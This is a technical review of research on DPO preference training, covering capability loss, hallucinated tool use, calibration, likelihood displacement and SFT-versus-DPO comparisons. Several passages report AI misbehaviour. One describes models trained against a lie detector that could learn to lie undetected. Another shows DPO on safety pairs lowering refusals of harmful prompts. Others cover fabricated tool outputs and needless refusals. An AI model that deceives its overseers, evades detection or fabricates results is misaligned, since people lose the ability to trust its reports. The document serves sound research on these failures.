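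In some preference pairs, the tool was missing. The chosen response stated that it was missing, and the rejected one contained a made-up tool and output. To keep the model from becoming passive, other pairs covered cases where the tool was available. In these, the chosen response used the tool correctly and the rejected one was a needless refusal.

| Model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Average task reward |
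|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| ReCall-7B | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| ReCall-7B, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| ReCall-7B after DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO removed about half of the task reward the model had gained from reinforcement learning. It also reduced hallucination, by much more than noise could explain with 296 questions per condition, but the model still hallucinated more than the original Qwen model. Telling the model not to use missing tools barely changed its task reward or how often it hallucinated.

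One DPO result on one 7B model is not enough to support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". A different balance between the two kinds of pair, or a different beta, might lose less reward for the same honesty. The average reward also doesn't show whether the model declined tasks it could have completed or tried them and made more mistakes, since either would lower the reward.

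### More factual answers without shorter ones

Preference pairs that reward precision can teach a model to write less instead of more accurately. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and another makes 50, of which 40 are true. The short answer has a precision of 90% and the long one 80%, so the short one becomes the chosen response even though it contains 31 fewer true claims. If most pairs look like this, a model can reduce the DPO loss by shortening its answers.

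Chen and colleagues prevented this by matching lengths. From the ten answers to each prompt, they took the pair with the largest difference in precision, provided that the difference exceeded 0.1 and the chosen answer was within 10% of the length of the rejected one. They dropped any prompt with no such pair. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining 3,700 pairs, after a round of SFT on the most precise answers to a separate set of prompts.

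The results below are averages over six sets of fact-seeking questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the tuned model's answer to the original's, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
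| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT on answers chosen only for precision cut the number of supported facts by a quarter. DPO on length-matched pairs then raised the number above its original level and increased precision by another 12 points. These results support length matching, but the two stages also used different losses. A DPO run on unmatched pairs would separate the effect of length matching from that of the loss.

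The win rate fell by 13 points during DPO, and the final model lost to the original on all six sets. Irrelevant facts in its answers may be the reason, since the DPO pairs had no check on relevance. Brevity can't explain the losses, because the final model's answers contained more supported facts on average than the original's. When Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward precision and the number of facts, the win rate dropped to 36.9%, and they found the answers padded with true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by calling him an immigration lawyer and then listing facts about immigration law. Rewarding precision together with a judge's view of the whole answer produced the 54.4% win rate in the table.

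These measures don't cover mathematics or general knowledge, but they show that a model can become less useful even as it makes fewer false claims and more true ones.

### Recognising its own mistakes

A model can also get better at solving problems while getting worse at noticing its errors. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO in two separate runs, each using a different kind of pair. In the forward run, the chosen response was a correct solution to a GSM8K training problem and the rejected response was an incorrect one. In the backward run, each prompt contained a problem and a proposed answer, and the chosen response gave the right verdict, PASS or FAIL. Both runs used LoRA, one pass over the data and a beta of 0.1.

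At test time, each model solved a problem and then judged its own answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages reported in the paper.

| Training | Problems | Solved | Own errors flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 291 (83.1%) | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 39 of 291 (13.4%) |
| Solutions (forward) | 350 | 303 (86.6%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) |
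| Verdicts (backward) | 250 | 209 (83.6%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the forward run, but this is only 1.3 standard errors if the scores are independent. The fall in flagged errors is a little over two standard errors in both runs, so it is probably real, though its size is very uncertain because there were so few errors.

Some of the fall could also come from a change in which errors remain. The forward model made 12 fewer mistakes. Even if the original model would have flagged all 12, it would also have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. The observed 44.7% is well below that.

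Both trained models gave the verdict FAIL less often, whether their answer was right or wrong. For the backward model this was partly an improvement, since 68% of its FAIL verdicts were correct (19 of 28), compared with 51% before training (40 of 79). Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes a model more confident in whatever it writes.

### Confidence after DPO

A larger comparison gives this idea some support. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B on seven question-answering tasks with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, using the same data for all three. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. For GSM8K and other tasks with free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

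The evaluation used two measures of confidence, calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten equal groups of answers, sorted by confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two measures can move in opposite directions. A model that gets 94% of problems right and reports 94% confidence every time has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes.

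| Model | Accuracy, average | Calibration error, average | AUROC, average | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.629 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.897 |

DPO raised accuracy and reduced calibration error. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower error to the higher accuracy. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC, fell slightly on average, but only because of GSM8K. Without that benchmark, average AUROC is 0.81 both before and after DPO, with losses on some tasks and gains on others. On GSM8K, AUROC fell sharply even though accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8%. The forward run above showed the same pattern on GSM8K with a different model.

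The paper explains this by the level of confidence each loss rewards. Suppose "Yes, this is correct" is the right verdict for 70% of a group of similar answers. SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%. DPO's loss depends on the margin, and is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.7, which is a margin of 0.85. With a beta of 0.1, reaching that margin requires the log odds of "Yes" over "No" to move by 8.5 from the reference model. If the reference model gave "Yes" a probability of 50%, the trained model would give it 99.98%. Training usually stops well before that point, but the loss still pushes the model towards near-certainty when the evidence justifies only moderate confidence.

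The original Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, which Xie and colleagues argue has a similar effect, so its confidence was probably too extreme before DPO. DPO might do more harm to a model that starts out well calibrated. The accuracy gains are also weak evidence of general capability, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests.

### An honesty pipeline with a supervised term

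Cundy and Gleave studied what happens when developers label preference data with the help of a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. In their simulated labelling, the truth is usually preferred to a lie that the detector catches, but a lie that it misses is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. A model trained on such labels could learn either to be honest or to lie without being caught.

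Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with SFT on the chosen responses, then with DPO. The DPO loss included an NLL term, weighted by an alpha of 0.2, that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The trained models lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, they lied in 15% of responses, compared with 22% for the original model. Reinforcement learning on the same data produced models that lied more than 85% of the time when the detector missed too many lies.

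Cundy and Gleave trained on honesty pairs with an NLL term, but they measured deception, not general capability, so their results don't show whether the term limits capability loss. They acknowledge that their dataset can't capture response quality or task success. The results don't show what the NLL term contributed to honesty either, because they varied beta and the detector's accuracy but kept alpha, the term's weight, at 0.2. The term also raises the probability of every response labeled as preferred, including some lies in this dataset.

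### Lost knowledge and withheld knowledge

A model that declines a question may have lost the knowledge needed to answer it, or may still be able to answer. If it can still answer, a different prompt or a better balance of preference pairs may recover the answer, but lost knowledge needs retraining.

Song and colleagues come closest to distinguishing lost knowledge from suppressed knowledge, because they recorded what the model knew before training. The best evidence is that the 13B model recovered from 27.5% correct after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to 49.7% after DPO, almost exactly its original score. DPO on other questions is unlikely to have retaught it that many facts, so SFT had probably suppressed them.

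In the experiments by Nikazad and Ramanujan and by Xie and colleagues, the model answers first and expresses doubt separately, so greater caution can't lower its accuracy. Any fall must come from something else, such as lost skill or a changed way of reasoning. Neither study found a fall on GSM8K after DPO. Xie and colleagues found that SFT on GSM8K's solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while SFT on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

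The other three studies don't show whether a model has lost an ability or just isn't using it. The task reward in Yin and colleagues' experiment scores a needless refusal much like a failed attempt. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model may have forgotten a fact missing from a long answer or merely left it out. Cundy and Gleave put the relevant facts in the prompt, so their test depends little on stored knowledge.

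A simple check, which none of these studies reports, is to score the same model on MMLU both by its written replies and by the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters. If honesty tuning lowers only the written score, the model probably still has the knowledge. For free-form questions, an evaluator can ask the model for its best guess on the ones it declined. In the worked example above, a model that had lost nothing would get about 8 of its 25 declined questions right. If it got only 2, it would have lost the other 6.

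## Why DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response

During DPO training, the chosen response often becomes less likely. Developers can see this by recording the log-probabilities of the training responses throughout a run, which show how DPO changes a model more directly than benchmark scores do. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) cites training logs from 2023 in which this happened, posted by one of DPO's inventors. Several papers in 2024 tried to explain it.

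### The gradient of the loss

For one preference pair, call the margin *m*, so that *m* = β(Δ<sub>w</sub> − Δ<sub>l</sub>) and the loss is −log σ(*m*). The slope of this loss is −σ(−*m*). Only the trained model's log-probabilities can change, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to its weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

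Each training step moves the weights against this gradient. The step combines a term that makes the chosen response more likely with a term that makes the rejected one less likely. Both terms are multiplied by βσ(−*m*), which depends only on the margin *m* when β is fixed.

The two runs below have the same margin on a pair and therefore the same loss. Changes in log-probability are in nats (natural-log units), so a rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.72 and a fall of one nat divides it by about 2.72.

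| Run | Change in chosen response (nats) | Change in rejected response (nats) | Margin with beta at 0.1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −60 | 0.1 × (−20 + 60) = 4 | 0.018 |
| B | +10 | −30 | 0.1 × (10 + 30) = 4 | 0.018 |

The loss gives no reason to prefer Run B, although it looks like the result a developer would want. A fall of 20 nats makes the exact chosen response about 500 million times less likely. Over 100 tokens, however, that averages only 0.2 nats per token, enough to lower a token's probability from 0.80 to 0.65. The model may still write something very similar to the chosen response.

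Run B also can't continue as far, because a log-probability can't rise above zero. A chosen response that starts at −22 can gain at most 22 nats, which adds 2.2 to the margin. To reach a margin of 4, training must also lower the rejected response's log-probability, which has no lower limit, by at least 18 nats.

### Why the chosen response falls too

Yan and colleagues compare how sensitive the DPO loss is to each response's probability. If the rejected response is a thousand times less likely than the chosen one, the loss is a thousand times more sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability. As that probability approaches zero, the loss's sensitivity to it grows without limit (for any beta below 1), while its sensitivity to the chosen response's probability approaches zero. They conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the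 rejected one.

This argument overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts the model's weights rather than directly adjusting the probability of a whole response. The weights produce a score called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues repeat the calculation for logits and find pushes of similar size for the two responses. The steep slope disappears because changing the logit of a very unlikely token barely changes its probability.

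A milder imbalance remains because, in their formula, the push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A chosen token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1 units, while a rejected token with a probability of 0.05 gets one of 0.95. Chosen tokens often already have a high probability, especially after SFT on the chosen responses, so the rejected response can change the model more. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small but the gradient remains too large.

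A strong push against the rejected response can lower the probability of the chosen one only if the two are connected. They usually are, because the same weights produce both and they often share much of their wording. Suppose the chosen response is "I can't help with that request" and the rejected one is "I can't assist with that, sorry". The first two words have the same probability in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel. The words "with that" also appear in both, but after slightly different contexts. A step that makes them less likely after "I can't assist" will probably also make them less likely after "I can't help".

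Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, worked out this connection for the simplest case, a response of one token. The model represents the prompt as a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token also has a list, called its unembedding, and the token's logit measures how well the two lists match. The chosen token would always gain probability if training could set every logit separately, but all the logits depend on the same hidden embedding. DPO moves that embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Any token whose unembedding points that way gets a higher logit, including tokens that appear in neither response.

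As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose each unembedding is one number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If training prefers "No" to "Never", it pushes in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards agreement, even though "No" expresses disagreement.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Probability after moving the hidden embedding by 2 |
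|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 76% |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 10% | 0.4% |

"No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never" before training and is now 63 times as likely, so the DPO loss has fallen, but most of the probability has moved to the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, trained each model briefly to give the chosen token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

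| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long responses or the SFT stage. But the chosen response's probability also fell with one prompt, one-token responses and no SFT, so none of the last three is necessary for the fall. Even a huge fall can be harmless, as in the last row, where the model still outputs yes.

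For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). They add up the hidden embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. In their theory, a higher score means a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. They tested this by running DPO on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. For all the models tested, the probability of the chosen responses fell more in sets with higher scores, and it rose with the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, didn't predict the changes.

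*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a later example from mathematics, a pair of answers to a question about how long a printer takes to print 200 pages. Both answers use the same division to reach the correct result of 12 minutes, and a reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91. After DPO, the log-probability of the chosen answer had fallen from −14.3 to −121.5 and that of the rejected answer from −43.4 to −443.2. This is a much larger version of Run A. It is only one pair, and a fall in the probability of one correct wording doesn't show that the model now gets the problem wrong.

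### Which responses gain the lost probability

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their main example of catastrophic displacement is a failed attempt at safety training. They had two instruct models answer each harmful prompt from the SORRY-Bench dataset twice, then paired the replies, preferring refusals to any other reply. Because the models were already fairly safe, both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model usually chose the preferred one. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.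 Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts.

As in the experiment with "No" and "Never", the model learned to prefer one refusal to another, and harmful answers became more likely. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response prevented the drop in refusals, and removing the pairs with the most similar responses raised refusals further. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

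*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way for probability to move, called the "squeezing effect". When training suppresses an unlikely response, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever output was already most likely. The paper uses this effect to explain why running DPO for too long on off-policy pairs makes even the desired responses less likely.

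The effect follows from the softmax. A step against one token lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of them rises the most. The table shows one large step against a token with a probability of 1%.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the model's favourite | 70% | +1.40 | 87.4% |
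| B | 20% | +0.40 | 9.2% |
| C | 9% | +0.18 | 3.3% |
| Rejected token | 1% | −1.98 | 0.04% |

The rejected token's probability could fall by only one percentage point, but A's rose by 17, almost all of which came from B and C. If B is the word that continues the chosen response, suppressing the rejected token has more than halved B's probability.

The table leaves out the part of the update that favours the chosen response. Where the two responses have the same context, that part cancels the changes to all the other logits, so only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change. Squeezing can therefore occur only after the responses diverge, when training lowers the probability of a rejected token in a context that does not occur in the chosen response.

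Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether this effect shapes a whole DPO run. They trained a model with DPO on general preference pairs and had the finished model answer new prompts. They then split the DPO gradient at each saved checkpoint into its chosen and rejected parts, and calculated whether each part was moving the model towards or away from those answers.

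On new prompts from the training distribution, the chosen part accounted for most of the effect on Pythia-2.8B's final answers, and the rejected part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset about similar tasks, the chosen part had the larger effect early in training, and the rejected part worked against it. Later in training, the rejected part had the larger effect and the chosen part worked against it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal.

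Wang and colleagues accept that a single step that suppresses a response shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely, but they object to using that local effect to explain the whole training run. The results support their objection for ordinary DPO on two small models. However, the results don't rule out squeezing as a cause of the falling probabilities, because the test measured what led to the final answers, not what happened to the chosen responses.

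### The three properties and a test in mathematics

Yan and colleagues combine these observations into three properties of DPO. The rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degenerates into suppressing that response, and the lost probability disperses over responses that are not in any preference pair. This dispersal differs from the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on the model's most probable responses.

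They demonstrated all three in a toy model, a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in training. Each response in the pairs started with a probability of 0.12. At first the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended. Later the chosen responses also lost probability, and the two unseen responses gained it.

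The toy model was trained on the same few pairs hundreds of times, whereas developers often run DPO for a single pass. Yan and colleagues argue that common tokens recur many times even within one pass, and that the toy model is meant to exaggerate the effect. The toy model therefore shows what prolonged training can do, but not how large the effect is in a normal run.

They also ran DPO on two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, using pairs of responses to MATH problems. In one set of 5,826 pairs, GPT-4 had picked the best and worst of eight responses written by the 33B model. The other sets used MATH's own solution as the chosen response, a Qwen model's response as the rejected one, or both. GPT-4 graded the tuned models on 2,000 MATH test problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test the models hadn't been trained on.

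The table shows changes relative to the model before DPO. Log-probabilities are in nats per token, and scores are the share of problems answered correctly, in percentage points.

| Model | Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | +2.2 | +5.8 |
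| 13B | MATH solutions | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| 13B | Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.6 | −1.8 |
| 13B | MATH solutions | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| 33B | Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.003 | −0.004 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| 33B | MATH solutions | Baichuan2-33B | +0.158 | −0.073 | +0.1 | −5.4 |
| 33B | Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
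| 33B | MATH solutions | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

The chosen responses became less likely only in the two runs where both responses came from Baichuan, and scores on both tests rose in those runs. Mathematics scores fell only in runs where the chosen responses became more likely. The 13B model's two losses on MATH are about three standard errors each, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore neither necessary for a loss in mathematics nor enough to cause one.

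However, the falls in log-probability in these runs were small, and larger falls might still do harm. At 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token answer loses 5 nats, whereas the chosen answer in Lan and colleagues' example lost 107 nats.

Yan and colleagues attribute the good results with Baichuan's own answers to the slow fall in the probability of the rejected responses. That explanation fits those two runs but not the others. Of the 13B runs, the one with the worst scores had the second-smallest fall. The source of the answers probably matters for other reasons too, such as how unfamiliar their style is to the model.

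### Is a higher probability better?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, question whether keeping the chosen response likely, the usual remedy for likelihood displacement, is a good goal. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on general preference data, using DPO and two related losses with six settings each. At regular intervals, they recorded the probability of the chosen responses and used a separate reward model to estimate how likely each of the model's answers to 433 varied prompts was to beat GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

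The win rate was often highest at middling probabilities of the chosen response, rather than rising steadily with the probability. For both models, a curve fitted the data about 25% better than a straight line. Widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses didn't reliably help either, and with DPO, very large gaps were associated with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

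Shi and colleagues argue that a modest fall in the chosen response's probability can be a benefit because it allows more diverse outputs. A preference pair contains one good answer out of many possible ones. A model that gives that exact wording a very high probability may be imitating the training text too closely, while a slightly lower probability lets it use other good wordings and adapt to new prompts. On this view, preventing the fall could make the model worse.

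They agree that the probability of the chosen response can fall too far. To detect this, they tracked how evenly the model spread its probability over its ten most likely next tokens. With DPO, the distribution became more even at first and then less even, and the reversal often came at about the point where the win rate began to drop. They interpret the reversal as a sign that tokens from the chosen responses have become less likely than other, less suitable ones. Probability may thus disperse early in a run and concentrate later, which would be consistent with both Yan and colleagues' account and the squeezing effect.

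The objection is strongest for open-ended writing, where many answers are equally good. Shi and colleagues found the opposite pattern on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where models that gave the chosen responses a higher probability scored higher. The trend was the same when GPT-4o scored the answers instead of a word-overlap metric, so stricter word matching doesn't explain it. For a developer worried about capability loss, this result matters more than the win rate, because benchmarks such as MMLU also depend on recalling facts.

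This is still only a correlation. The runs differed in beta and similar settings, which affect how much the whole model changes. A setting that allows more change could lower both the probability of the chosen responses and factual recall without one causing the other. The win rates are also limited because they are based on a reward model's ratings of which answers were better, not on whether the answers were correct. The prompts included some reasoning questions, but the main results include no separate mathematics score.

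### From safety prompts to mathematics problems

A model could become less likely to write a particular refusal without getting worse at arithmetic. Training on safety pairs can lower a GSM8K score only if it also changes the probabilities of answers to mathematics problems. Ren and Sutherland's framework describes how this could happen, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the first token of a response to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests.

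For one small DPO step on a safety pair, the change in the log-probability of a correct solution *y′* to a mathematics problem *x′* is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g' \cdot g_w - g' \cdot g_l\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, and *g′*, *g*<sub>w</sub> and *g*<sub>l</sub> are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the solution, the chosen response and the rejected response. Each gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that text more likely. The dot product of two gradients is positive if a small step along one also makes the other text more likely, negative if it makes the other text less likely, and zero if it has no first-order effect on the other text.

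A worked mathematics solution becomes less likely if it resembles the rejected response more than the chosen one. This is quite possible with safety pairs, where the chosen response is often a short refusal and the rejected one may be a long, well-organised set of instructions with quantities and numbered steps. The solution is closer in form to the instructions. Lowering the probability of thousands of such responses could make the model less likely to write step-by-step answers in general, even though none of the pairs contains a mathematics problem.

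This remains a hypothesis. To support it, an experiment would have to show that the gradients overlap in this way, that correct solutions become less likely during safety training, and that this, rather than refusals or formatting, lowers accuracy. The strongest evidence would come from removing the overlap, for example by leaving out the pairs that conflict most with correct solutions, and seeing whether the lost accuracy returns. The formula also holds only for small steps. Its error grows with the square of the learning rate, so it may be a poor guide to runs with high rates, where some of the largest capability losses occur.

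The studies above establish separate parts of this chain. Razin and colleagues showed that DPO on safety pairs can move probability to unwanted responses, but they measured a loss of refusals, not of skill. Wang and colleagues found that suppressing rejected responses affects answers to prompts outside the training data, though those prompts covered similar tasks. Yan and colleagues measured both probabilities and mathematics scores, but their training pairs were also about mathematics, and the chosen responses became more likely in the runs that lost accuracy. Benchmark results such as Llama's 4.9-point fall on MMLU after training on refusals show that losses occur but don't identify displacement as the cause.

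A developer can test part of the link with little compute by saving a few hundred of the model's own correct GSM8K solutions before safety training, then measuring their log-probabilities and the model's accuracy at that point and at each checkpoint. If the solutions become much less likely while accuracy holds, the model probably now writes correct answers in other ways. If accuracy falls while the solutions stay just as likely, their displacement is a poor explanation for the drop, and it makes more sense to check refusals, answer format and response length first.

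## Whether the loss function or the training pairs cause the drop

When a score falls after DPO, the cause may be the DPO loss or the preference pairs. To separate the two, an experiment has to change one and keep the other the same. Few safety or honesty studies do this, so most of the evidence comes from models trained on legal, medical, multilingual or mathematical data.

### SFT and DPO on similar data

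Thede and colleagues compared SFT and DPO on seven released instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They adapted each model to legal work and, separately, to medicine. SFT used 60,000 examples, half from the domain, and DPO used 126,000 pairs, 40% from the domain. The rest was general data. They made one pass over the data with each method.

The CapTrack suite has 52 measures from 28 benchmarks. Beyond GSM8K, it covers code, reasoning, performance in other languages, answer length, tool use and citations. All changes are percentages of the original model's score.

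SFT reduced capability far more than DPO did. In a controlled comparison with the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size, capability fell by an average of 12.66% after SFT and 2.71% after DPO. The drop after DPO was about the same, 2.43%, in the main runs, where DPO's learning rate was a fifth of SFT's. On legal data, the Llama models' reasoning scores fell by 8.2% after SFT and 1.2% after DPO. Gemma's knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% after SFT, mostly in mathematics and code, while DPO largely preserved them.

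Performance in other languages fell by about 9% in some DPO runs and by up to 29.4% after SFT. But running DPO after SFT repaired some of the damage, reducing the Llama models' loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

DPO raised scores on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, by more than SFT did for five of the seven models, so the small capability loss under DPO doesn't seem to be simply because it changed the models little. In the medical runs, however, SFT often raised scores more on the two classification tests.

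These results are evidence against the assumption that DPO is the main source of capability loss when a developer runs SFT and then DPO, but they don't rule it out for every dataset. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' safety runs, Llama lost 24 points on IFEval, 14 of them during DPO.

The controlled comparison matched the amount and mix of data, but not necessarily the responses themselves, and SFT trains a model to copy the style of its examples. After SFT on legal data, a measure of answer length fell by 35.8% for Llama and 39.3% for Gemma, while DPO reduced it by at most 6.7%. Llama also wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps after SFT. Some of the damage may therefore come from short example answers rather than from the SFT loss.

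The paper also may not have tested ordinary DPO. Its equation shows the ordinary DPO loss, but its settings include an "RPO alpha" of 0.2. In common training software, a setting with that name adds an NLL term on the chosen response. If Thede and colleagues used it that way, they measured DPO with a supervised term, and that term might partly explain the low forgetting.

### SFT and DPO on the same chosen responses

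In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the loss function. They had each model write 64 responses to every prompt and used a separate reward model to score them. SFT trained on the highest-scoring response, while DPO used that response as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. They tested the trained models on reading comprehension, knowledge, common sense and language tasks in seven European languages.

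Training the 3B model aya separately in each language lowered its scores by an average of 6.1 points with SFT and didn't change them with DPO. Both methods used the same chosen responses, so the style of those responses can't explain the difference. The learning rate might explain it, because it was 40 times higher for SFT. Developers tend to use higher rates for SFT, so the experiment fairly compares two common recipes, but it's a poor test of the loss functions alone.

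Two other projects report similar results. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of a large model, reports that plain SFT quickly reduced general capability, even with a broad mixture of data, while DPO was much more robust. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) compared several preference losses for teaching a model new facts. All of them, including ordinary DPO, changed the average score on six general benchmarks (MMLU and GSM8K among them) by less than the measurement error of 0.5. However, half of the training data was general preference pairs, and the paper doesn't measure how much they helped.

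### What the mitigation tests found

Thede and colleagues tested whether more suitable data would reduce forgetting in their medium-sized models by replacing the legal mixture with an equal amount of Tulu 3, a general dataset for instruction and preference training. Forgetting did not fall consistently. Mathematics and reasoning scores were slightly lower with the general data, while accuracy on reworded questions fell less. Removing the general part of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

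They also tried two ways of limiting how much training changed the model, mainly on models trained with SFT. One averaged the trained weights with the original ones, and the other trained small LoRA corrections instead of all the weights. Both preserved more general capability but lost some of the legal gains. These tests show that a broad label such as "legal" or "general" predicts forgetting poorly. The choice of data may still matter, because two general datasets can contain very different responses.

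### Random pairs and near-miss pairs

Experiments in mathematics show how much the training pairs matter when the loss function stays the same. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) ran DPO on three 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Their baseline randomly paired correct and incorrect solutions, judged only by the final answer. Their method used a program called MathVerifier to select wrong solutions that were nearly right.

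MathVerifier compares each solution with a reference and scores six kinds of error, including missing steps, contradictions and bad algebra. The researchers started with about 600,000 solutions and removed those that were empty, perfect or very poor, which left about 10,000 pairs. In one pair, a customer buys four $3 notebooks at a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the full price of $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8.

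| Starting model | MATH, before DPO | MATH, random pairs | MATH, selected pairs | GSM8K, before DPO | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 55.3% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct after SFT on mathematics | 65.2% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 77.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | 76.2% | 75.3% | 77.7% | 83.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

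Training on random pairs lowered MATH scores by 0.8 to 1.1 points and raised GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 0.8, while training on selected pairs raised both. One passage in the paper says that random pairs improved the first model on MATH, but its results table shows a drop. The random-pair figures are averages over five training runs, and the MATH drops are about three to four times the standard error across runs. That standard error doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of test problems.

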